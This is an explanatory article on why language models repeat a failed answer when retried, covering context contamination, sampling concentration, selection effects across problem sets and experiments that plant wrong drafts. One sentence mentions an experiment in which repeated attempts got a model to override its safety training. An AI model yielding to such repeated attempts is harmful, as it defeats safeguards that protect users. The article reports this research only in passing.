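# Why language models repeat the same mistake after being told it failed

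## What counts as repeating a mistake, and how a model makes a second attempt

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models, and people who use them often find that when they report a wrong answer, the model gives it again. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) begins with a typical case. A user asks a coding assistant to fix a bug. The fix fails, so the user pastes the error message into the chat, and the assistant returns the same fix. After several rounds of this, the user is close to giving up and opens a new session, where the model writes a different solution that works.

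Repeated mistakes are common enough that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives users advice on handling them. Its *Best practices* for its coding assistant advises users who have corrected the same problem more than twice to clear the session and write a better opening request, because failed approaches clutter the conversation.

The model's weights were the same for the last failed fix and the one that worked. The two attempts differed in their input and in the random sampling of the output. Much of the research on repeated mistakes tries to separate the effects of these two differences.

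### Four outcomes of a retry

A retry is another attempt at the same task after a signal that the last one failed. Suppose a program reads prices from a spreadsheet and crashes because Python cannot turn the text "1,299" into a number. The assistant's first fix strips spaces from the text but leaves the comma in place. The user pastes the error back in.

If the assistant now returns exactly the same line of code, that is a *verbatim repeat*. If it strips the spaces with a different command, that is a *same-approach repeat*, because the new code is still based on the mistaken idea that spaces are the problem. If it keeps only the digits before the comma, the program runs but records a price of 1, which is a *new error*. If it deletes the comma, it has made a *correction*.

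Verbatim repeats are the easiest to count, but the count still depends on the rule used. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask models to revise short texts until they meet checkable demands such as an exact word count. They compare each unsuccessful draft with all earlier ones and count it as a repeat only if it matches one byte for byte. A model that alternates between two bad fixes is stuck even though it never repeats its latest attempt, so they also check how each run of attempts ends. A run that ends in three identical drafts is a fixed point, and one that ends by going twice through the same block of two to four drafts is a cycle.

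When a task has a short final answer, researchers often compare only the final answers. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, give models mathematics problems, challenge each answer, and sort the replies into correct, incorrect-new and incorrect-old. This method is easy and reliable, but it doesn't show whether the model changed its approach. A model can reach the old wrong number by new reasoning, or repeat its faulty reasoning and reach a different number, which then counts as new.

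Judging whether a model has repeated an approach requires a measure of how similar two lines of reasoning are, and most tasks have no good one. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures similarity in the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four whole numbers by ordinary arithmetic to make 24. Each attempt is an arithmetic expression, which can be drawn as a tree with the numbers as leaves and the operations as branching points. The tree edit distance between two attempts is the smallest number of changes (inserting, deleting or relabelling a node) that turns one tree into the other. A short distance between a failed attempt and the next one proves little by itself, because two attempts by the same model tend to be similar anyway. The paper therefore also measures the distance from the failed attempt to answers the model wrote without seeing it.

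A study that reports only final accuracy can't distinguish repeated mistakes from new ones. Suppose two assistants each retry 100 failed problems and get 20 right. On the other 80, one repeats its old answers and the other gives new wrong ones. Both score 20%, but their faults differ, and software that blocks previous answers would change only the first assistant's behaviour. For this reason, *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026), a study of models that play games, counts exact repeats of a failed move separately from illegal moves of every kind.

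### What goes into the model the second time

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) that determine how it responds to any input. Ordinary use doesn't change them, so a model that receives an error message does not learn from it the way it learned from its training data. The message is just more input. In Nam and colleagues' notation, a model with weights θ answers a question *x* by drawing a reply *y* from a probability distribution π_θ(· | *x*). Later in the conversation it draws from π_θ(· | *x*, *c*), with the same θ, where *c* is the text that has accumulated in the meantime.

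A model's *context* is all the text it receives when it writes its next reply, including its own earlier replies. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a working memory, as distinct from the training data. The model does not keep this memory between turns. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the standard interface to Claude is stateless, so the calling program sends the full conversation every time. An option in beta lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation for a few minutes, which saves sending it again. A developer can also write the earlier replies, so an experimenter can plant a failed attempt that the model never made.

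For an assistant that acts as well as talks, another layer of software, called the *harness*, decides what the context holds. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness around Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. The harness combines the instructions, the user's request and the history into one long prompt. Software splits the prompt into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number. The model produces new tokens, which are converted back into text. If that text contains a request for an action, such as running the tests, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the end of the prompt and calls the model again. In Codex, the new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, partly so that the servers can reuse earlier computation.

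A failed command therefore stays in the context word for word, with its error message after it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, notes that nearly every agent framework works this way, and writes the step as

C_{t+1} = C_t ⊕ (a_t, o_t)

where C_t is the context at step *t*, a_t the action the model wrote, o_t what came back, and ⊕ means "with this appended".

The context of a retry doesn't always include everything from the earlier attempt. When a conversation grows too long, Codex compacts it, replacing the history with a shorter substitute. Many current models also write out reasoning before they reply, but that reasoning doesn't always stay in the context for later turns. According to Anthropic, recent Claude models keep it by default, while the interface removes it for older ones. When one of those older models retries, its context includes the failed fix but not the reasoning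 that led to it.

### How the model draws a reply

The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the context. The software picks one token and adds it to the context, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next position. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

Such products quickly become tiny, so researchers add logarithms instead. The *log-probability* of a reply is the sum of the natural logarithms of its token probabilities, measured in *nats*. A rise of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.72. If a fix is 20 tokens long and each token has a probability of 0.95, the fix has a probability of 0.36, or a log-probability of −1.03 nats. At 0.7 per token, the log-probability falls to −7.13 nats, which is less than one chance in a thousand. A long verbatim repeat is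 therefore very unlikely to be a coincidence, and the repeated token must have been close to certain at almost every position.

A second attempt also depends on how the software picks each token. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token, so the same context produces the same reply each time, apart from small numerical differences between runs. The software can instead draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, after adjusting those probabilities by a setting called *temperature*. At temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become roughly 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20 at a temperature of 2. Users cannot always adjust the temperature. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists it among the settings that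 have no effect on this 2026 model.

*Entropy* measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the sum of −p ln p over all the possibilities, where p is the probability of each. Ten equally likely answers have an entropy of 2.30 nats. If one answer has a probability of 0.91 and the other nine have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.50 nats. If one answer is certain, the entropy is zero. A less formal term is *output diversity*, which means how much a model's answers differ when someone asks it the same thing many times. When the answers concentrate on one or a few possibilities, researchers call this *mode collapse*.

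*Pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct, depends partly on how diverse the attempts are. Five copies of one wrong answer score no better than one copy. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the usual form of pass@k from retrying. In that form, the model makes each attempt independently, from the question alone, whereas in a conversation it makes them one after another, with the earlier attempts in its context.

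The text in a model's context strongly influences what it writes next, which is desirable for most purposes. If a few solved examples come before a new problem, the model will usually follow their pattern, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. A failed attempt in the context is also an example of how to answer the question, even if the next line says it was wrong.

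### What training does before anyone asks a question

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. They then adjust it, and two kinds of adjustment matter here.

*Preference tuning* moves a model towards replies that people rate higher. In the version that uses a reward model, raters pick the better of two replies to the same prompt. Developers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any reply a score r. They fit the scores so that the chance of raters preferring reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). The language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more probable. A penalty usually limits how far the model moves from its starting version.

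Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, without a separate reward model. It measures how much each reply's log-probability has changed from its value under a frozen copy of the starting model. Training then increases the chosen reply's change relative to the rejected reply's. Because only this difference matters, training can succeed by making the chosen reply more likely or the rejected reply less likely.

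In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program replaces the rater. The model works through a mathematics problem or writes some code, and the program checks the final answer or runs the tests. Typically, the model receives a reward only at the end, which is one for a correct result and zero for an incorrect one. The training algorithm then makes the tokens of successful replies more probable. The reward depends only on whether the answer passed, not on whether the reasoning was sound. Liu and colleagues point out that most such training consists of single exchanges, with one question and one answer. A model trained that way has not been trained to respond to being told to try again.

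### Three candidate explanations

One explanation is that the model's answers are too *concentrated*. If nearly all the probability is on one wrong fix, a second sample will most likely be the same fix, unless being told about the failure shifts much of that probability elsewhere. On this explanation, the model already favored the mistake before the conversation began, so a *clean restart*, which means retrying with the failed attempt deleted from the context, should help little. With greedy decoding and an otherwise unchanged context, it should produce the same wrong fix again.

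*Context contamination* is the explanation that a failed attempt left in the context makes the next attempt resemble it, because the model copies it directly or reuses its structure in subtler ways. Cheng and colleagues call this contextual drag, and Nam and colleagues call it pigeonholing, a term they also apply to suggestions from the user. Contamination could make a model repeat a mistake that it would seldom have made on its own, and deleting the failed attempt should help.

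The model may also fail to understand the feedback. Gumaan reports that people who build agents usually assume that the model is small and does not really understand the error message, and that a stronger one would recover. "Understand" can simply mean here that the content of the message changes the next reply in the right direction. The model may also treat the feedback as untrustworthy. This is sometimes the right response, because users make mistakes too, and a model that gave way to every challenge would abandon good answers along with bad ones. To test whether models give way, Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest the same arbitrary answer, 36, for every problem.

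This last account is more or less plausible depending on what the model is told. A user who asks "Are you sure?" hasn't reported a failure, and one who writes "Try again" implies a failure but gives no details. An interpreter's error message comes from actually running the code, and the checkers that Jiang and colleagues use report every remaining fault exactly. A repeated mistake is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot use feedback if it follows a vague question, and stronger evidence if it follows an exact report.

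The three explanations are compatible, and any of them could explain why opening a new session helped the user. The new session removed the failed fixes from the context. The model also sampled another answer, which might have succeeded in the old session too. People who start again also tend to describe the problem better, as Anthropic advises them to do.

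## Mathematical models of retrying

We can use simple probability models to work out the separate effects of concentrated answers and context contamination on a retry. In these models, retries can succeed less often than first attempts even without either mechanism, because the problems that need a retry are harder than average.

### Drawing twice from the same answers

Suppose that feedback has no effect on a model, so that it draws every answer to a question from the same distribution q. The chance that two draws give the same answer is called the *collision probability*:

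Coll(q) = Σ q(y)²

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. Take a question with four candidate answers. The model gives answer A with probability 0.7 and answers B, C and D with probability 0.1 each. Two draws both give A with probability 0.49, and they both give B with probability 0.01, as they do for C and D. The collision probability is 0.52.

Liu and colleagues use this quantity to explain why models repeat themselves after reinforcement learning. Such training, they argue, lowers the entropy H of a model's answers, and low entropy forces the collision probability up:

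Coll(q) ≥ exp(−H(q))

The proof uses Jensen's inequality. The collision probability is the average of q(Y) when Y is drawn from q, because the sum weights each answer's probability by that same probability. Since the logarithm is concave, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. So ln Coll(q) is at least the average of ln q(Y), which is −H(q) by definition.

In the example the entropy is 0.94 nats, so the floor is 0.39, below the true value of 0.52. If all four answers were equally likely, the floor and the true value would both be 0.25. If A had a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the floor would be 0.85 and the true value 0.94. Liu and colleagues add a formula that they describe as tighter, but it always equals one divided by the number of possible answers (0.25 here), which can never exceed the original floor.

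Collisions include repeated correct answers, so a high collision probability doesn't always mean repeated mistakes. If B is the correct answer, the chance that a wrong first answer comes up again is (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01) / 0.9, or 0.57. If A is correct instead, the chance is 0.03 / 0.3, or 0.10, although the entropy is the same. Concentrating probability on one answer causes repeated mistakes when that answer is wrong, but mostly prevents the first mistake when it is right.

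One language model that Liu and colleagues trained gave the same answer in all five turns on about 70% of the problems it never solved. If those problems were all alike and "try again" had no effect, a single answer would need about 93% of the probability that goes to wrong answers to produce this much repetition, since 0.93⁵ is about 0.70.

These models depend on what counts as an answer. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that an agent must fix so that the project's tests pass. Separate runs of the same agent typically diverged at the fifth token, and even with greedy decoding they diverged at about the 56th because of small numerical differences between runs. In one pair of runs, the reasoning matched for 93 tokens, after which the agent planned to search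 for a particular class in one run and to check the source code more widely in the other. In the first run it put its patch in the wrong place and failed, while the second run succeeded. Long, independently written replies therefore almost never match word for word. Their final answers or underlying approaches may still often be the same, so the entropy of the full text is a poor guide to how often a model repeats an approach.

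### Using the history of failures

A model that receives the whole conversation can draw its answers from a different distribution on each attempt. Liu and colleagues compare two classes of *policy*, a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. A history-ignoring policy, which they call parallel, receives only the question, so it uses the same probabilities on every attempt. A history-using policy, which they call sequential, also receives the earlier answers and the feedback on them, and can change its probabilities after each failure.

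Every history-ignoring policy also belongs to the larger class, because a rule can receive the history and do nothing with it. The best history-using policy must therefore do at least as well as the best history-ignoring one:

max over history-using policies of E[Succ@k] ≥ max over history-ignoring policies of E[Succ@k]

Here E[Succ@k] is the probability of a correct answer within k attempts.

The gain can come from ruling out answers that have failed. In the example where B is correct, a model that has tried A can set A's probability to zero and rescale the rest, which raises the chance of B from 0.10 to 0.33. Over two attempts, ruling out the first failure raises the chance of success from 0.19 to 0.36.

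Information theorists have studied the value of memory in guessing games. Let the probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 now stand for the chance that each candidate is the right one. A guesser with a memory tries the candidates in order of probability and needs 1.6 guesses on average. A guesser without one, who draws at random in proportion to these probabilities, needs four. *Are Guessing, Source Coding, and Tasks Partitioning Birds of a Feather?* (2020) describes Sundaresan's result that a guesser without memory does best by drawing in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities. The average number of guesses is then the square of the sum of those roots, or 3.2 here. For answers one token long, this method is the same as sampling at a temperature of 2. In this example, the extra randomness recovers only about a third of the benefit of memory.

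The inequality between the two classes compares the best possible policies, not the policy a particular model has learned. A trained chatbot is one of many history-using policies, and it can easily do worse than if it ignored the history. Suppose that seeing A in the context raises the probability of A from 0.7 to 0.9 and shrinks the others in proportion. The chance of B then falls from 0.10 to about 0.03, even though the inequality still holds. When Liu and colleagues derive the success rate over k turns, they assume that each later attempt is at least as likely to succeed as an independent draw. This is true of a policy that rules out failed answers, but false under context contamination. The mathematics shows that a better way of retrying exists, but experiments are needed to determine whether training produces it.

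### A model of context contamination

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, builds the harm from failed attempts into a formal model, the Context-Contaminated Restart Model. An agent has to complete T steps in a row, such as calls to a search engine or a code interpreter, and an attempt succeeds only if every step does. In a clean context, each step fails with probability ε₀. After a failed attempt, whose record stays in the context, each step fails with a higher probability ε₁. The chances that a whole attempt succeeds are

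p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T in a clean context, and p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T in a contaminated one,

so p₁ is smaller than p₀. The model treats contamination as all or nothing: a second failure in the context does no more harm than one.

An agent that keeps its history fails K times in a row if it fails once with a clean context and then K − 1 times with a contaminated one. An agent that starts clean every time fails K times with a clean context. Their chances of success within K attempts are

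history kept: 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1)

clean restarts: 1 − (1 − p₀)^K

Subtracting the upper line from the lower gives the advantage of clean restarts:

(1 − p₀) × [(1 − p₁)^(K−1) − (1 − p₀)^(K−1)]

Since p₁ is smaller than p₀, 1 − p₁ is larger than 1 − p₀. The bracket is therefore positive whenever K is at least 2, and clean restarts do better. Yang's printed proof reverses the inequality. It starts from p₁ > p₀, against the paper's own assumption, which makes the difference negative, yet it still concludes that clean restarts do better. The result is correct, but it is also close to an assumption, since a model in which a dirty context does harm will naturally favour a clean one. The formula adds the size of the effect for given values of p₀ and p₁.

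Yang takes those values from Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*. Verdent sells a coding agent, which solved 76.1% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. Setting p₀ to 0.761 and solving the history-kept formula for the p₁ that gives 0.812 at K = 3 yields p₁ = 0.113. With clean restarts, the same agent would reach

1 − 0.239³ = 0.986

against 1 − 0.239 × 0.887² = 0.812 with its history kept. The ratio is about 1.21, so by this account clearing the context would solve 21% more tasks for the same number of attempts. Put the other way, anyone who assumed three independent attempts with equal odds would overestimate pass@3 by 17.4 percentage points. The gap widens for higher targets. A 95% chance of success would take 3 attempts with clean restarts and 15 with the history kept.

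Yang also converts the two success rates into error rates per step. Assuming eight steps, ε₀ is 0.034 and ε₁ is 0.239, so each step is about seven times as likely to fail after a failed attempt (a "cascade ratio" of 7.1). The ratio depends partly on the assumed number of steps, and the same success rates give 3.7 for a one-step task and nearly 8 for a very long one.

The evidence behind these values is weak. Yang reports that the model fits the data with an error below 0.001, but the model has one free number, p₁, and only one score to match, so a near-perfect fit was certain. Simulations in the paper also agree with the formulas, but they draw their attempts from the same assumed probabilities, so they check only the algebra. What Verdent measured is also unclear. Yang treats the three attempts as sharing one context, but Verdent describes them only as consecutive attempts on the same issue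 and doesn't say that the failed ones stayed in the context. Its stated motive is that developers work through "iterative trials and rollbacks".

### Harder problems are left for the retry

The success rate can also fall from one attempt to the next when the attempts don't affect each other. Suppose a model has 1,000 problems. On every attempt, it solves each of 500 easy ones with probability 0.8 and each of 500 hard ones with probability 0.1. On the first attempt it solves 400 easy problems and 50 hard ones, a success rate of 0.45. Of the 550 left over, 100 are easy and 450 are hard. On the second attempt it solves 80 easy problems and 45 hard ones, or 125 out of 550, a rate of 0.23. On the third attempt the rate is 0.13.

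The model's first attempt solves most of the easy problems, so the retries fall mainly on hard ones, even though the model has become no worse at any single problem. This *selection effect* can create a large gap between expected and actual scores. Someone who knew only the average success rate of 0.45 and assumed the same odds on every problem would predict that three attempts solve 83% of the problems, but they actually solve 63%.

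Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, give the general form. Let p be the chance that one attempt solves a given problem, and let P₀(p) describe how p varies over the whole set. A problem survives n independent attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so among the survivors the distribution becomes

Pₙ(p) = P₀(p)(1 − p)ⁿ / ∫ P₀(p)(1 − p)ⁿ dp

The factor (1 − p)ⁿ is smallest for the easiest problems, so each round shifts the weight towards hard ones. Meir and colleagues prove that the average success rate falls with every attempt as long as the problems differ in difficulty at all. If P₀ is a beta distribution with shape parameters α and β, the rate falls from α/(α + β) on the first attempt to α/(α + β + n) after n failures.

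Anyone with many tasks can reduce the number of attempts needed by moving on after every failure and coming back later. In simulations based on recorded runs of a coding agent, Meir and colleagues found that this solved the same number of issues with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts than staying with each issue until the agent solved it.

The decline can continue for a very long time. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that k independent attempts all fail shrinks exponentially, as (1 − p)^k. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found this pattern on each of 128 mathematics problems. But the average failure rate across all the problems shrank much more slowly, roughly as a power of k, because some problems had success rates close to zero. An exception supports their explanation. In a related experiment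 on getting models to override their safety training, one model complied with every request within the allowed number of attempts. It therefore had no nearly impossible requests, and its failure rate fell faster than any power law. For the coding agent in the simulations, Meir and colleagues estimate an exponent of 0.12, which means that doubling the number of attempts eventually removes only about 8% of the unsolved issues.

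Agents that start fresh on every attempt show the same decline. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six separate runs of its coding agent with GPT-4. The share of issues solved by at least one run rose from 17.9% after one run to 32.7% after six. The average success rate on the issues still unsolved, calculated from the paper's figures, was 17.9% for the first run, then 7.3%, 4.5%, 3.2%, 2.4% and 2.0%. No run had another run's failures in its context, so contamination between attempts cannot explain the decline.

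### Whether the SWE-bench fit rules out selection

Yang also looks at two agents that made fresh, independent attempts, using scores from *Unified Software Engineering Agent as AI Software Engineer* (2025). One went from 33.3% on a single attempt to 49.5% within five, and the other from 26.8% to 44.1%. Assuming that every attempt has the same odds of success overestimates these five-attempt scores by 37 and 35 points. The exact gaps are uncertain, because the researchers measured single attempts on 1,271 tasks and repeated attempts on a sample of 295. Yang attributes the gaps to differences in difficulty between tasks but does not model those differences. If they can produce a gap of 35 points over five attempts, they could plausibly produce one of 17 points over three.

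Selection alone can reproduce the contamination formula exactly. Suppose that an agent always solves 73.1% of the tasks and solves each of the other 26.9% with probability 0.113 on every attempt, with no contamination. Its first-attempt score is 0.731 + 0.269 × 0.113, or 0.761. After K attempts, the unsolved share is 0.269 × 0.887^K, which equals 0.239 × 0.887^(K−1), as in the contamination model. The same construction works for any p₀ and p₁, with (1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁) as the share of hard tasks. The two models therefore predict the same pass@k for every k, so these scores cannot distinguish them. Their predictions differ for clean restarts. With three attempts, the contamination model predicts that clearing the context would raise Verdent's score from 81.2% to 98.6%, while the selection model predicts that it would stay at 81.2%.

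Tasks in this benchmark differ greatly in difficulty. In the repeated runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, Mistral's coding model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks on an average attempt. If it had the same chance of solving every task, it would solve 99% of them at least once in five attempts and 10% of them every time, but the actual figures were 76.2% and 49.1%. The model was almost certain to solve many tasks and almost certain to fail many others, and this mixture makes retries look ineffective.

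Contamination may still have lowered Verdent's score. The two effects often occur together and are hard to separate afterwards. *Unified Software Engineering Agent as AI Software Engineer* includes a dataset of 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks that earlier agents had failed, with the failed patch included in the task description. An agent that solved 45.6% of the full benchmark solved 8% of these. The researchers saw it keep editing misplaced patches when it should have discarded them, as contamination would predict. But the tasks were also unusually hard, since earlier agents had failed them.

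### What a clean restart should change

The table uses the same four-answer question, with B correct, after the model has answered A. It compares a retry that keeps the failed answer in the context with a clean restart.

| Effect of the failed answer | History kept: repeats A | History kept: gives B | Clean restart: repeats A | Clean restart: gives B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
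| Makes A more likely (contamination) | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Rules A out | 0 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Restarting with a clean context restores the model's original answer probabilities. If the history has no effect, restarting changes nothing. If seeing the failed answer makes the model more likely to repeat it, restarting raises the chance of success, but only to that of a first attempt. If the model makes good use of the history, restarting lowers the chance of success because it removes the information that the earlier answer was wrong.

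Because selection affects success rates across a set of problems, a researcher should measure contamination by comparing two retries of the same failed problems, one with the history and one without. In the example with easy and hard problems, a clean restart succeeds on 23% of the failed problems, compared with 45% for first attempts, even though nothing has contaminated the context. If retries with the history succeeded on 15%, selection would account for 22 points of the 30-point fall and contamination for 8.

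A clean restart usually deletes the feedback along with the failed attempt, so this comparison measures the harm from the attempt minus the benefit of the feedback. Equal scores could mean that neither has any effect or that the two cancel out. Meir and colleagues compared retries with and without the wrong answer and a note that it had failed. Including this history lowered a small model's score on school mathematics by about four points after two attempts per problem and made almost no difference to a larger model's.

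## Experiments that place a failed attempt in the context

The most direct way to measure context contamination is to put a failed attempt in a model's context and compare its answers with those it gives to the same problems without one. Because the problems are the same, the selection effect cannot explain a difference in accuracy.

Planting a failed attempt puts a wrong answer into the context, makes the context longer, and usually adds new instructions about what to do with that answer. Experiments differ in which of these changes they hold constant and in whether the model is told that the attempt failed.

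Several of the researchers compare the effect to *anchoring*, a bias in human judgement that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. People who estimate a quantity tend to start from a number they have just seen and adjust it too little. In one experiment, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, even though the number was irrelevant to the question. A failed answer might influence a model in the same way, even when the model has good reason to reject it. The comparison applies only to behaviour, since the causes in people and in models could be quite different.

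### Wrong drafts of hard problems

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, on eight tasks in mathematics, science, code and puzzles. In the baseline condition, a model received only the problem. In the others, it also received one or two wrong solutions, called drafts, and instructions to check each draft step by step, give a verdict and then write a correct solution.

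The drafts came from the three open-weight models that did best on each task, so a model sometimes received its own wrong solution and sometimes another model's. The researchers kept only problems on which these three models had produced at least two correct and two incorrect answers. This left 10 of the 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, and 653 of 1,362 puzzles in the Game of 24. A retry could plausibly help on these problems. The results don't show how much a wrong draft would lower a model's score on a full benchmark, because a full benchmark also includes problems that the models almost always or almost never solve.

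Cheng and colleagues report a typical drop in accuracy of 10 to 20 percentage points, but the results vary widely. With one wrong draft, the accuracy of OpenAI's small open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B on the 2024 AIME problems fell from 51.9% to 17.5%. GPT-5 fell from 87.5% to 81.7% on the 2025 problems. Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 98.8% on the 2024 problems with one draft and fell to 95% with two. In the Game of 24, which the researchers gave only to open-weight models, the drops with one draft ranged from 20 to 43 points. Accuracy also rose in a few cases. On one set of competition problems, Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, went from 21.9% to 27.0% with two wrong drafts. Stronger models had written those drafts, which may have contained useful steps.

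Sampling more answers did not remove the harm from a failed draft. When GPT-OSS-20B had five chances at each 2024 AIME problem, it solved 83% of them at least once without a draft in its context and 40% with one. When the model repeatedly revised its own latest answer, its accuracy fell from round to round, while a majority vote among independent answers became more accurate with more answers.

The length of the context cannot explain these results, because correct drafts generally raised accuracy. The instructions are harder to rule out, because the baseline prompt was a single line and the other prompts were long. Cheng and colleagues also tested a prompt that included the wrong draft but did not ask the model to check it. GPT-OSS-20B then scored 41.3% on the 2024 AIME problems, so most of its 34-point drop depended on being asked to check the draft. Removing that request made almost no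 difference in the Game of 24.

### How closely new answers resemble the draft

Lower accuracy can come from new mistakes as well as repeated ones, so Cheng and colleagues also measured the tree edit distance between the draft and each new answer in the Game of 24.

Suppose the numbers are 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the failed draft is (6 × 4) + (3 − 2), which makes 25. Drawn as a tree, it has a plus sign at the top, a multiplication and a subtraction below it, and the four numbers at the bottom. Changing the plus sign to a multiplication sign gives (6 × 4) × (3 − 2), which makes 24, so the distance between the two is 1. Another solution, (6 × 2) + (4 × 3), is at a distance of 4 from the draft, because three of the numbers have to change and the minus sign has to become a multiplication sign.

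Both of these answers are correct and equally good, though one is closer to the draft. Cheng and colleagues use distance only to measure resemblance, not quality. They found that answers written after reading the wrong draft were closer to it, on average, than answers the same model wrote without it. The original prompt invited the model to reuse sound ideas from the draft, but the gap remained when the researchers removed that invitation.

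They conclude that models inherit the draft's pattern of reasoning. The trees represent only a model's final expression, so they directly show only that the answers have similar structures. Together with the lower accuracy on the same puzzles, this is good evidence that models repeat the same approach, although similar expressions could come from different lines of reasoning.

### Telling the model that the draft is wrong

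In the conditions described so far, the model had to detect that the draft was wrong. Cheng and colleagues also tried a prompt that called the draft incorrect several times, in capital letters, and told the model not to copy its final answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

| Task and model | No draft | Wrong draft, model asked to check it | Wrong draft, no request to check | Wrong draft, labelled incorrect |
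|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024: GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 | 43.8 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| AIME 2024: GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 17.5 |
| AIME 2024: Nemotron-32B | 83.8 | 67.5 | 66.9 | 76.9 |
| AIME 2024: Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 43.8 | 48.8 |
| Game of 24: GPT-OSS-120B | 77.3 | 56.9 | 57.2 | 62.6 |
| Game of 24: GPT-OSS-20B | 78.3 | 41.6 | 39.8 | 74.4 |
| Game of 24: Nemotron-32B | 79.5 | 56.7 | 51.0 | 74.1 |
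| Game of 24: Qwen3-32B | 78.5 | 43.4 | 41.6 | 60.5 |

No model in the table regained its full baseline score on these tasks. But the label often helped a great deal, cutting GPT-OSS-20B's loss in the Game of 24 from 37 points to 4. It made GPT-OSS-120B worse on all four sets of competition mathematics, for reasons that are unclear. The AIME rows are less reliable than the Game of 24 rows because they rest on ten problems, so each problem is worth ten points.

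Labelling a draft as wrong also rules out one answer. This barely helps on the AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, but it helps more on a question with four options. On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Nemotron-32B was an exception in the results because it did better with a labelled wrong draft (80%) than with no draft (67%). It scored 33% when the wrong draft was unlabelled. The benefit of the label may have outweighed the harm from the draft.

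A model may make better use of an error it has found for itself. To test this, Cheng and colleagues looked only at the runs with unlabelled drafts where the model had correctly said the draft was wrong. In these runs, Nemotron-32B scored 93.3% on the 2024 AIME problems, above its baseline of 83.8%, while GPT-OSS-20B scored 28.5%, still far below its baseline of 51.9%. The runs in which a model spots the error are probably its better ones, which could account for some of Nemotron's gain. GPT-OSS-20B scored low despite this favourable selection, which suggests that recognising the mistake was not enough for it to avoid the draft's influence.

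The same researchers reduced the harm by having models filter the drafts first and by training a model to start over after finding an error, but neither method removed it completely.

### Repetition when nobody objects

Nam and colleagues studied what happens when the model gets no sign that anything is wrong. In one version, the user asks the same question several times without comment, the assistant gives the same wrong answer each time, and the user then asks again. In the other version, there are no earlier rounds, and the user suggests the wrong answer when asking the question.

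One experiment tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 43 questions about geometric shapes and on programming problems. The error planted in the context was usually the model's own most common mistake. Accuracy fell by an average of 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. It fell by 37% in mathematics and 36% in coding when the error appeared as the assistant's earlier mistake, and by 39% and 45% when it appeared as the user's suggestion.

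For the coding test, the researchers chose 50 problems that each model had failed on its first try. The condition without a planted error was therefore a clean restart, and the comparison shows how much worse a model does on the same problems when mistakes remain in its context. In a real retry, an error message or complaint would normally follow the failed code, but this experiment included no such feedback. A model that repeated its answer may only have been consistent, because nobody had told it to change anything. The experiment is evidence that models copy what is in the context, but it does not test whether they disregard a correction.

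Models lost more accuracy when the context contained more earlier mistakes. The researchers measured this on three small open-weight models, using multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. One earlier mistake lowered accuracy by 10% to 42%, depending on the model, and five lowered it by 24% to 62%. This contradicts a simplifying assumption in Yang's formal model of retrying, that two failures in the context do no more harm than one.

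The multiple-choice format also makes copying easy to detect. The researchers picked a wrong option at random, often one the model would seldom have chosen. Each question had three wrong options, so a later wrong answer unrelated to the planted one would match it about a third of the time. On difficult science questions, between 45% and 87% of wrong answers matched after two planted mistakes, depending on the model. After ten, the range was 75% to 99%. A single suggestion from the user had much less consistent effects. For the smallest model, only 35% of wrong answers matched the suggestion, which is close to chance.

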